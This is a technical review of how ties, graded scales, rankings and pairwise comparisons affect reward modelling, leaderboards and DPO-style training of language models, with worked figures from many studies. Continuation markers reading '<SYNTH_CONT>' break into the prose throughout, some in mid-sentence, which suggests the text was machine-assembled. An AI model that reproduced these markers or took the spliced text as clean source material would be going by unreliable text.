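Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, also replaced Bradley-Terry with a Rao-Kupper model in DPO. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, with ties making up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each set. A pair counted as a tie if GPT-4 gave both responses the same overall score. For example, two correct answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois each scored 8.5, yet a widely used version of the dataset labels one of them as preferred.

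With both Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, the new method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO on 1,500 held-out pairs and on RewardBench. But it also did better on data without ties, so part of its advantage must come from its threshold. The threshold requires a winner to lead by more than a fixed amount, much like the margin in Llama 2's loss.

Equal scores are also an unreliable sign of equal quality. The AI judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When it compared the responses directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied although the study's reference standard ranked one response above the other. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Some ties in UltraFeedback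 may also result from a coarse scale.

### Bias from forced choices

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculated what happens when annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but must always pick a winner. They assumed that annotators choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. A Bradley-Terry reward model then underestimates every difference in scores, even with unlimited data. For a true difference of 1.39, it learns 1.25 when ν = 2, which matches the half-win figure in the table above, and 0.84 when ν = 5.

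The error is proportionally larger for small differences. With ν = 5, the model shrinks very small differences by 44% and large ones by at most 0.96 points. The order of any two responses stays correct, so this bias alone wouldn't mislead a system that only picks the better one. It matters more for methods that use the size of the difference, including RLHF, which weighs reward against drift from the original model.

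To correct the bias, Liu and colleagues solve for the true difference during training and use it in the loss. They tested this with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons, which contain no ties. The accuracy of a very small model, Pythia-160M, rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with ν = 5. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, the corrected version beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama3-70b as the judge and in 53.7% with Qwen2-72b.

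It is unclear how much of this improvement has to do with ties. For small differences, the correction multiplies the quantity in the loss by 1.8, which is similar to raising β. A parameter of 5 also implies far more ties than the researchers' AI judges found. Equal responses would tie two thirds of the time, and a response 100 times as strong as the other would still tie in 4.6% of comparisons. When asked whether the two responses in each of Anthropic's more than 160,000 pairs were equally good, Llama3-70b found 847 ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2-72b found 3,553 (about 2%).

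A final experiment used these tie labels. The full dataset had too few ties to affect training, so the researchers built smaller training sets with increasing shares of ties. The tie-aware method's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with that share and was largest when every pair was a tie. The all-tie set is the easiest possible test for the tie-aware method, because ordinary DPO then learns only from pairs that a judge considered equal. One judge also found four times as many ties as the other, which shows how much such a dataset depends on who labels it.

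### From tied responses to equal models

A reward model scores individual responses, so a tie between two responses is direct evidence about the scores it has to learn. A leaderboard instead scores whole language models. If two models correctly answer "What is the capital of France?", their responses should tie, but the tie doesn't show that the models are equally capable.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ties help to rate models. It used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text conversations, 24,000 on search and 30,000 on images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. That is close to the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes in the larger log described above, so the figure probably includes both.

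The researchers went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings with the actual result. They tested four rating systems this way, including the Elo system from chess and an online version of Bradley-Terry. In these systems, a tie moves the two ratings closer together. The researchers then repeated the test without updating the ratings after ties, while still counting ties among the results to predict.

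Ignoring ties improved accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. These gains are small. For example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy on the search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Discarding the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from having fewer updates.

To investigate why ties occur, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' ratings mattered much less. Ties were noticeably rarer only in the tenth of pairings with the largest rating differences, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

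Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that ties don't indicate equal ability, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson's model, in which ties depend only on how close two competitors are, also predicts a small effect. With its tie parameter set to 1, two equally strong language models tie 33% of the time. If one wins three times as often as it loses, they still tie 30% of the time, a ratio of 0.91. The test that ignored ties better supports the paper's conclusion.

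However, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties on Arena were concentrated among pairs of models with small preference margins. The margin is the distance between 50% and a model's share of the votes that pick a winner. The two findings can both be true if close pairs of models tie more often on average, but most of the variation between individual votes comes from the prompts.

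The mix of prompts can distort ratings. Suppose 40% of prompts are so easy that models A and B always tie, and A wins 75% of the comparisons on the rest. Overall, A wins 45% of the votes, B wins 15% and 40% are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 65%. If the share of easy prompts then rises to 70%, that win rate falls to 57.5%, although neither model has changed. Dropping the ties gives 75% in both cases.

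Dropping ties can mislead too. Suppose 1,000 users compare a model with a slightly modified copy, and 950 declare a tie, 30 prefer the original and 20 prefer the copy. If the ties are dropped, the original wins 60% of the time, which suggests a clear advantage that 95% of users did not notice. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 50.5%. The first number is useful to a developer who wants to know which model is better when they differ, and the second to one who wants to know whether users would notice a switch. Publishing wins, losses and ties separately lets readers calculate both.

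### When to offer a tie

A tie option is most useful when many pairs are close and annotators would otherwise guess. Suppose two responses are almost equally good and a third of annotators see no difference. In 900 forced choices, about 300 answers are random guesses, which add noise without favouring the better response. A tie option removes this noise and leaves the other 600 answers unchanged, so the developer can estimate the difference between the responses as precisely as with 1,350 forced choices. This holds whether the developer drops the ties or counts them as half-wins, as long as they don't treat each tie as a random guess when calculating uncertainty.

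A forced choice is more informative than offering a tie option if annotators who would have chosen a tie still pick the better response often enough. When a third of the answers would be ties, these annotators' margin above 50% must be at least 45% of the other annotators' margin. For example, if annotators with a clear preference pick the better response 60% of the time, those without one must pick it at least 54.5% of the time.

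The Llama 2 figures given earlier give some idea of how informative such guesses are. The reward model's agreement with annotators exceeded chance by less than half as much for the weakest preferences as for the "slightly better" ones. This supports offering a tie option, but a reward model's agreement is only an indirect measure of quality, and low-confidence answers still helped in OpenAI's summarisation project.

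A graded scale can force a choice but include a category for very weak preferences. The developer can then decide later whether to drop those answers, give them less weight or treat them as ties. This only works if annotators use the category consistently, and a guess in that category still looks like a small preference.

An evaluation with a tie option needs extra votes to make up for the ties. Lee excludes ties because they do not show which model is better. At a 5% significance level and with a 90% chance of detection, Lee estimates that detecting a true win rate of 56% takes about 731 votes that pick a winner. If 35% of votes are ties, the evaluation needs about 1,125 votes in total.

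For reward models, "both good" and "both bad" are worth separating only if the training method uses the distinction, for example to set a minimum acceptable score, as in Rho and Lee's method. Otherwise the extra button takes up annotators' attention with no benefit to training. A project that wants to compare "both bad" rates from different months should have annotators judge some of the same responses each time, since their standards may have risen.

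## What annotation experiments show about time and consistency

Professional translators spent less time on each translation when they saw two, three or four at once instead of one, and their scores agreed slightly better. This suggests that people can judge a few long texts together without becoming careless. But these translators scored the texts rather than ranking them. Apparently no one has published an experiment in which people had equal time to rank language model responses and to compare them in pairs.

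### One to four translations on a screen

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators judge Japanese versions of 38 English documents, which included news articles, narrated videos and screenshots of social media posts. Each document had ten translations, nine by AI systems and one by a person. The annotators marked minor and major errors and gave each translated segment (roughly a paragraph) a score from 0 to 100%. They eventually saw every translation of a document, one to four at a time on screen. Some translations appeared twice to test whether annotators judged them the same way both times.

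| Translations per screen | Seconds per translated segment | Gap between two annotators, in points | Gap between an annotator's two scores, in points | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing annotators two translations at once instead of one accounted for most of the time saved. Annotators were fastest and disagreed least with three, the number Zouhar and colleagues recommend. When asked for the most translations they could handle at once, two annotators said two, three said three and one said four.

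The evidence for showing annotators more than one translation at a time is stronger than the evidence for showing exactly three. Annotators were least consistent with themselves when they saw two translations and most consistent when they saw four, which doesn't fit a simple account in which more translations overload them. The best number also varied with the material. For news, annotators spent 43.0 seconds per translation when they saw three at once and 81.1 seconds when they saw one. For social media posts, they spent 55.7 seconds per translation with three, which was no faster than with one, and 39.2 seconds with two.

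Part of the time saving may reflect less thorough work. With three translations on the screen, the time per segment fell by 31%, but the time per marked error fell by only 13% because annotators marked fewer errors. The gap between the average scores of the best and worst systems also shrank, from 22.4 points when annotators saw one translation at a time to 18.7 points when they saw three. This 17% drop is close to the 15% drop in disagreement, so annotators may have agreed more closely partly because their scores varied less.

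Zouhar and colleagues also ranked the systems using only part of the data and checked how well this matched the ranking from all of it, a measure that doesn't depend on the spread of scores. The average correlation stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 regardless of how many translations were on the screen. Showing three translations let annotators judge about 45% more segments per hour, and each judgment was about as useful for telling the systems apart.

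Other features of the project affected annotation time and disagreement at least as much as the number of translations shown. In a smaller trial with different annotators and fewer systems, judging one translation at a time took 167 seconds per segment, more than twice as long as in the main experiment. In the same trial, clearer guidelines and a better interface reduced disagreement from 15.9 to 13.4 points, although annotators saw no extra translations.

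These times give a rough idea of how long ranking might take. Multiplying the time per translation by the number shown gives 111 seconds for a screen of two, 161 for three and 237 for four. If ranking took as long as scoring, ranking three equally good translations would give 1.6 times as much information per hour as comparing pairs, and ranking four would give 1.8 times as much. Annotators disagreed by 19.0 points both with two translations and with four, so showing more translations did not appear to add noise that would cancel this advantage. But ranking may take longer than scoring, because an annotator can give two translations the same score of 80%, but has to choose between them or declare a tie when ranking them.

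### How neighbouring responses affect a judgment

A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. Similar translations nearby lowered scores by about 0.2 points. Both effects are small on a 100-point scale, but some systems' average scores were less than a point apart. A project that always showed one system beside strong competitors could therefore rank it too low. Zouhar and colleagues avoided this by choosing the translations for each screen at random.

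A strong translation shown beside weaker ones should affect a ranking less than a set of scores. If it makes a weaker translation look slightly worse, the order of the two stays the same. It might still change the order of two weaker translations, but average scores can't show whether it does.

Seeing other responses can also make a judgment better informed. An annotator may not notice that an explanation leaves out a step until another response includes it. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* measured how consistently annotators marked errors that occurred in two translations. For Chinese-English, they marked 27% of shared errors at the same place when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them side by side. For English-German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

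There was also a smaller improvement for translations that had not appeared side by side. The researchers suggest that comparing translations had refined the annotators' standards for what counts as an error. However, they collected the separate judgments in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so experience with other annotation work could also have contributed.

Several methods use this benefit without asking for a ranking. Zouhar and colleagues mention RankME, which Novikova, Dušek and Rieser published in 2018 for evaluating computer-generated text. In RankME, annotators see several outputs side by side and score each one. The scores imply an order and also record how large the differences are.

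### Do people agree more when they choose than when they score?

In four studies, researchers measured how well annotators agreed when they chose directly between two items and when they judged each item separately. To compare the two formats, the researchers converted each pair of separate judgments into a preference. All the agreement measures below correct for chance and have a maximum of 1.

| Material | Measure | Agreement from separate judgments | Agreement from direct choices |
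|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English translations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| English-German translations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Chinese paintings | Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot responses | Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Image captions | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Direct choices always score higher, but usually only slightly. The translation rows come from *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, which also tested a third format, in which annotators saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both. With this format, agreement rose to 0.25 for Chinese-English and 0.36 for English-German. For English-German, at least, most of the benefit came from examining both texts closely rather than from simply choosing the better one.

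However, the researchers estimate that the simple choice cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. It identified the same better system as the other two formats in nine of ten comparisons. It produced the most ties, 19% for Chinese-English and 16% for English-German, compared with about 7% when annotators judged translations separately. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest on the shortest segments. The researchers suspect that longer texts overload annotators, which would also be a problem for long chatbot responses.

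The paintings row comes from the study by Zhao and colleagues, whose experts also agreed more on the overall order of paintings when they compared them in pairs than when they scored them. The experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours scoring. To control for the number of judgments, the researchers converted each expert's scores into preferences on the same 612 pairs per category of painting. Both methods then had the same number of preferences, but the comparisons had still taken far more time.

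One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and produced an order that correlated at 0.86 with that of the full panel of five. Scores from three experts took about an hour and a half in total and reached 0.91. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each uses the panel's order from the same format, and three of the five experts will tend to resemble their own panel more than one does. Still, higher agreement per judgment does not guarantee a better result per hour.

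One expert never declared a tie, while another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that excessive ties hid real differences in quality. When the experts saw the same pair again later in the session, they gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. Their answers formed cycles in at most 4.5% of the sets of three paintings the researchers checked.

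The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* took 10.2 seconds to score a caption and 9.5 seconds to choose between two captions for the same image. With ten questions per format, this difference is weak evidence that comparing is faster. The agreement figures come from different sets of items, and easier pairs alone raise agreement. Kappa rose to 0.85 when the two items differed more in quality. The paper also cites a study of paintings in which a score took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Zhao and colleagues' experts, who judged five qualities of each painting, showed no such gap, with median times of 12 to 46 seconds for a painting and 21 to 28 seconds for a pair.

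### When scores and choices contradict each other

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of feedback on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Annotators scored responses from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better of two, with "equal" as a third option. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs, little better than the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of answers with the same share of ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, and in 14% the two formats favoured opposite responses. Mismatches were more common when the responses were close in quality. Annotators' explanations for some pairs suggest that they also valued different things in each format. For example, they chose a dense, detailed response over a dull one but gave the detailed one a low score for ignoring part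 of the instructions.

The evaluation format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with those of an older OpenAI model, the system trained on choices improved on Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. They conclude that each evaluation format favours the system trained on the same format. With 553 prompts, however, the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance, so the evidence that scores favour the score-trained system is weak.

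Some of the mismatch between formats comes from ordinary inconsistency. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course compared and scored chatbot responses at different times, using 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Participants' choices matched their own scores in 60% of pairs and another participant's choices in 59%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people also contradict themselves within one format when they repeat comparisons after only three days.

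Random inconsistency is probably not the whole explanation. Dsouza and Kovatchev looked for responses on which two annotators disagreed strongly, and found an overlap of only about a quarter between the scoring and choice formats. They conclude that scores and choices may measure related but different things. Psychologists have studied a similar effect with other kinds of options. Zouhar and colleagues cite Hsee's 1996 work on why preferences can reverse when people evaluate two options together instead of separately.

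This matters for InstructGPT, whose labelers scored each response before ranking the set. Scoring first may have made the rankings more careful, but it may also have led labelers to rank responses by the standards they would use to judge each one on its own. None of these studies had people score a set of responses and then rank it, so they can't show which effect was larger.

### The cost of judging long responses

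Long responses take minutes to compare, rather than the seconds needed for captions or paintings. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a document, a deliberately difficult question about it and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took about seven minutes on average (419 seconds). Four annotators who judged the same 100 items agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47).

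When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, the time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds. They marked about five passages per answer, which gives far more detail than a single choice. The increase was presumably small because annotators had already noticed these strengths and weaknesses while reading. Ordering responses that an annotator has already read carefully may also take little extra time, but ranking four responses instead of two would still add two long answers to read.

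Research reports take even longer to compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a study of AI systems that search the scientific literature, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five experts to read sets of three reports on the same question and award gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers then split the rankings into pairs, so 200 questions gave 600 pairs, each with judgments from two experts.

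In this case, the time rose to 90 minutes when experts also had to flag irrelevant passages, check whether citations supported the claims and answer questions about each report. Checking citations is new work, while the annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study mostly recorded opinions they had already formed.

The experts gave the same answer (first report better, second better or a tie) on only 55.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues counted a pair as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other didn't. They report that agreement rises to 82.9% if each such pair counts as half an agreement, but that could raise it to at most 77.5%. The 82.9% figure makes sense if each counts as a full agreement, which would mean that the experts preferred opposite reports in about 17% of pairs.

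The available figures can't separate the effect of ranking three reports at once from the effect of comparing reports of similar quality. Three similar evaluations that used pairwise preferences report agreement of 68%, 68.4% and 84%, but they compared only three or four systems. Hwang and colleagues compared six, several of them similar in quality, and found substantially higher agreement when they limited the analysis to three systems of clearly different quality. The studies also treat ties differently.

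### Cheaper ways to get an order

Annotators can provide most of the information in a ranking of a small set by naming only the best and worst items. This method, called best-worst scaling, dates from 1991. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) used it with sets of four to measure how closely sentences were related in meaning. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. Those two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

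An item's score is the share of its appearances in which people chose it as best, minus the share in which they chose it as worst. If an item appears in eight sets and people choose it as best five times and worst once, it scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. According to the paper, reliable scores need about twice as many sets as there are items. For 100 items, that means about 200 sets of four, while comparing every pair once would take 4,950 tasks.

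Under the Plackett-Luce model, naming both the best and the worst of four equally good responses provides as much information as 3.58 separate comparisons, or 93% of the information in a full ranking. Real annotators may provide less, because part of that value depends on the model's assumption that coming last is especially informative. But they don't have to order the two middle responses, which is often the hardest decision and adds only 0.25 comparisons' worth of information.

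An interface can also build a full ranking from pairs by using earlier answers to choose the next pair. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) tested this with medical images. Sorting 50 images took just over 200 comparisons, while comparing every pair took 1,225. Sorting took 10.6 minutes and comparing every pair took 25.1, and agreement between raters was slightly higher with sorting (0.77 against 0.71).

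The number of comparisons fell by 83% but the total time fell by only 58%, because each comparison took about 3.1 seconds instead of 1.2. Sorting probably pairs similar images more often, and those are harder to tell apart. Counting only comparisons would therefore overestimate the time saved.

The limits of two to four that the translators named are more relevant to comparing page-long responses than the familiar rule of thumb of no more than about seven items at once. The number seven is best known from George Miller's 1956 paper on short-term memory and judgment, which discussed simple items such as tones and digits, so it is weak evidence of how many long responses someone can keep in mind. OpenAI's rankings of up to nine responses exceeded both limits.

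### Ranking against pairs

The closest thing to a direct test is *Marking reliability studies 2017* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017), which compared ways of judging school exam essays for Ofqual, England's exams regulator. According to Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload*, paired comparison was as reliable as rank ordering and took about as long. It was also as accurate as two examiners using rank ordering, and took significantly less time. If anything, this favours pairs, but the article describes rank ordering as judging essays against examples supplied by the exam board, which differs from putting several new responses in order.

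Another study of essays, *Judges’ views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, came closer to N-wise ranking. Fifteen English examiners each judged 100 pairs of essays and ranked eight packs of ten, so they had to consider 200 essays for the pairs and 80 for the rankings. If the essays were equally good and examiners followed Plackett-Luce, the eight rankings would give as much information as about 113 pairwise comparisons, slightly more than the 100 pairs. The study collected the examiners' opinions of the two methods through interviews and questionnaires, so it doesn't test whether they ranked ten essays as reliably as they would under Plackett-Luce.

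A fair test on language model responses would give the same annotators equal time with each format and check which format's answers better predict other people's judgments on new prompts. It would need to vary response length, since reading takes much of the annotators' time. At CH-Wang and colleagues' rate of seven minutes per comparison, ranking four responses would have to take less than 27 minutes to provide more information per hour than comparing pairs, even if annotators ranked as carefully as they compared.

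## What training experiments show

Papers on training language models with rankings usually report better results than ordinary DPO. Much of this advantage comes from loss functions that also work on pairs, better handling of ties, or letting the ranking method learn from more text. When two methods use the same rankings, a joint ranking loss does about as well as splitting them into pairs, or slightly better.

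A ranking method can therefore outperform a pairwise one for several reasons. Ranked data may be better than paired data, which would be a reason to ask annotators for rankings. A joint loss may work better than splitting the same rankings into pairs, which would only be a reason to change the training code. Or the ranking method may have had more responses, labels or computing time.

In the five experiments from 2025 and 2026 discussed below, reward models, AI judges and automatic correctness checks ranked the responses, rather than people. A reward model can score five responses almost as easily as two, so these experiments don't capture the main drawback of ranking, which is the time it takes annotators.

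### Ranking DPO and related losses

Let g be the part of DPO's implied reward that depends on the response, β × log(probability now / probability at the start). The other part depends only on the prompt, and it cancels at every stage of a Plackett-Luce ranking just as it does for a pair. As Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, this leaves a loss for the whole ranking:

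loss = [log(exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_N)) − g_1] + [log(exp(g_2) + … + exp(g_N)) − g_2] + … + [log(exp(g_(N−1)) + exp(g_N)) − g_(N−1)].

This is ranking DPO, and with two responses it becomes ordinary DPO. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of response A, left B's unchanged and halved C's. The values of g are then 0.069, 0 and −0.069. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is 0.357 × 0.517 = 0.185, up from one in six before training, and the loss has fallen from 1.79 to 1.69.

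Earlier methods used rankings in other ways. RRHF (2023) scores each response by p, the average log-probability per token that the language model gives it. For every pair, it adds max(0, p_lower − p_higher) to the loss, which penalizes the model when the lower-ranked response has the higher p. It also trains the model to imitate the best response. PRO (2024) uses the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole list. LiPO (2025) draws on search engine research and sums −w × log σ(s_higher − s_lower) over all pairs, where s is the model's score for a response. The weight w is larger when swapping the two responses would do more damage near the top of the list.

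*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) replaces Plackett-Luce with other models of choice, in a framework called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). The best version uses a Mallows model, in which only the order of the responses matters. Each step down the true order multiplies a response's chance of being chosen by the same number φ, which lies between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, the better of two responses is chosen 67% of the time, however much better it is. For a pair, the loss uses σ(g_lower − g_higher) in place of DPO's −log σ(g_higher − g_lower). This limits the influence of pairs that the language model gets badly wrong, some of which may be mislabelled. RCPO also accepts incomplete rankings, such as the top two of five.

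Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, designed GraphDPO for rankings with ties. For each response i that beats at least one other, the loss is

log(exp(g_i) + the sum of exp(g_j) over the responses that i beats) − g_i,

and GraphDPO averages this over those responses. Tied responses never compete with each other. On a strict ranking, the result is just the ranking DPO loss divided by N − 1.

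To guard against wrong labels, Wu and colleagues' own method gives weight 1 − ρ to the loss on the observed ranking and weight ρ to the loss on the ranking that is currently least likely under the model. That ranking is always the reverse of the model's current order, so finding it only requires sorting.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) treats each ranking as two overlapping pools of responses, one preferred and one less preferred, and trains the language model to separate them. Higher-ranked responses get more weight in the preferred pool, and lower-ranked responses get more weight in the less preferred pool. One version of the method, f-RPO, raises σ(g) for the preferred pool and lowers it for the other. The loss therefore depends on each response's own g, whereas DPO uses only the differences in g between responses.

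| Method | Models trained | Source of the order | N | Baseline trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B | Reward model | 5 | DPO on best and worst, and on implied pairs |
| GraphDPO | Two versions of Qwen3 4B | Correctness checks | 8 | DPO on best and worst |
| Robust ranking DPO | Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | GPT-4's scores or a reward model | 4 | DPO on one chosen and one rejected response |
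| f-RPO | Qwen, Llama and Gemma, 0.5B to 8B | Reward model | 5 | DPO on all ten pairs |

At the start of training every g is zero, so one can calculate how hard each loss first pushes on five responses ranked A to E. The next table shows these pushes, scaled so that the push on A is 1. A negative number means the loss lowers the response's implied reward.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
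| DPO, best against worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| DPO, all ten pairs | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Ranking DPO | 1 | 0.69 | 0.27 | −0.35 | −1.60 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two only | 1 | 0.69 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Mallows, top two only | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| f-RPO | 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 | −0.47 | −1.36 |

Ranking DPO and f-RPO begin training with similar updates, so differences in their results must arise later. The Mallows loss initially treats the second-best response the same as the three unranked ones, so identifying it adds nothing until the rewards diverge.

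### The same rankings, joint or split

The cleanest comparison of the two losses uses robots and images instead of text. Roboticists have long wanted to learn more from each question than a single choice reveals. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues had people rank three robot movements because naming only the best would not show how the other two compared.

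In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026), Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. After each practice attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna received four random sets of three, four or five images from the robot's past attempts and ranked the images in each set by progress on the task. One reward model learned from these rankings with a joint loss, and another learned from the pairs they implied. The number and length of the rankings were the same for both. A third reward model learned from four pairs of images per attempt, with one query for each pair. The researchers ran every version with five random seeds and measured how often the trained robot succeeded.

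| Feedback and loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, joint | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 3, split | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, joint | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, split | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, joint | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 5, split | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The joint loss did better in three of the nine matched comparisons and worse in six. Its largest lead, 26% against 7% on the button task, has a p-value of 0.045 on its own and 0.405 after correction for the nine tests. The paper takes this lead as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help, but one difference this large is unsurprising among nine noisy comparisons.

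The experiment could not have detected the advantage that theory predicts. When the items are equally good, splitting rankings of three to five items into pairs loses only 4% to 8% of the information, and the experiment's standard errors range from 3 to 22 percentage points.

More surprisingly, rankings did not beat pairs. For the same number of queries, the rankings covered 1.5 to 2.5 times as many images and should have been equivalent to 2.3 to 5.4 times as many comparisons. Yet the average success rate over all tasks and ranking lengths was 52% with the joint loss, 54% with splitting and 55% with pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* emphasises that at least one ranking length was competitive on every task, but choosing the best of three lengths after seeing the results favours rankings.

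More comparisons might not have helped the robots on the door and button tasks. The study's oracle baseline succeeded 100% and 88% of the time on these tasks, about twice as often as most versions trained on AI feedback, so the labels or the learned reward probably limited success. On the drawer task, the amount of feedback seemed to matter. With one three-way ranking per attempt instead of four, success fell from 74% to 49% with the joint loss and from 83% to 55% with splitting, although individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

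These results may not carry over to text. How far a drawer is open is a single visible quantity, but one response can be better than another in some ways and worse in others. Ranking an extra image also takes an AI model little time, while an extra long response adds a lot of reading. Each robot learned only one task, which is like training a reward model on a single prompt, so the experiment can't show whether it is better to cover more prompts or rank more responses to each.

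Haldar and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models. They collected responses to 4,000 prompts from five model configurations of different strengths, ranked the responses with a reward model, and kept only the 2,279 prompts where neighbouring responses differed clearly in score. Each update used 16 rankings for ranking DPO and 160 pairs for ordinary DPO. Because 16 rankings of five responses contain 160 pairs, both methods had the same amount of preference data and the same number of updates. The researchers then measured how well each trained model's probabilities ordered new sets of responses, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

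| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on all pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Ranking DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

The joint loss did better each time, by 0.005 to 0.014. For the smallest and largest models, the difference was several times the variation between random seeds. But the test set had only 369 prompts, and the clear gaps between responses made the rankings unusually clean. The weakest of the five model configurations came last on 80% of prompts before filtering, so a model could learn much of the ranking just by recognising that configuration's responses.

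f-RPO gained far more than ranking DPO did, and from the same rankings. Its advantage must come from the form of the loss. The paper proves that f-RPO also works with two responses, but its comparison with DPO doesn't include a version of f-RPO trained on pairs, which would show how much of the gain depends on rankings.

Tang and Feng found a much larger drop in performance from splitting rankings into pairs. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then made seven pairs by matching the best response with the other four and the second-best with the remaining three. A model trained on these pairs with DPO won 38.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, while one trained with a Plackett-Luce loss on the same top two places won 47.7%. Training took 11.5 hours on the pairs and 3.5 hours with the Plackett-Luce loss.

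Overfitting may explain part of this gap, since InstructGPT's developers saw it when they shuffled pairs from the same ranking. Tang and Feng's training time suggests that they also treated the pairs as separate examples, which would mean using the best response four times in one pass through the data. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together would reduce the 14 response evaluations to 5 and remove most of the extra computation. The result is therefore a good argument against treating pairs from one ranking as separate examples, but only weak evidence for a joint loss.

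### Training only on the best and worst

A simpler way to use a ranking is to keep the best and worst responses and train on that pair with DPO. Tang and Feng note that many academic studies do this with responses scored by a reward model.

The resulting pairs differ from those a project would get by generating two responses per prompt. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five responses are 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, while two random responses are 1.1 apart. The wider gap makes the label more reliable, but it requires generating and judging three more responses per prompt. A paper that compares ranking DPO with this baseline therefore isn't testing rankings against ordinary pairs.

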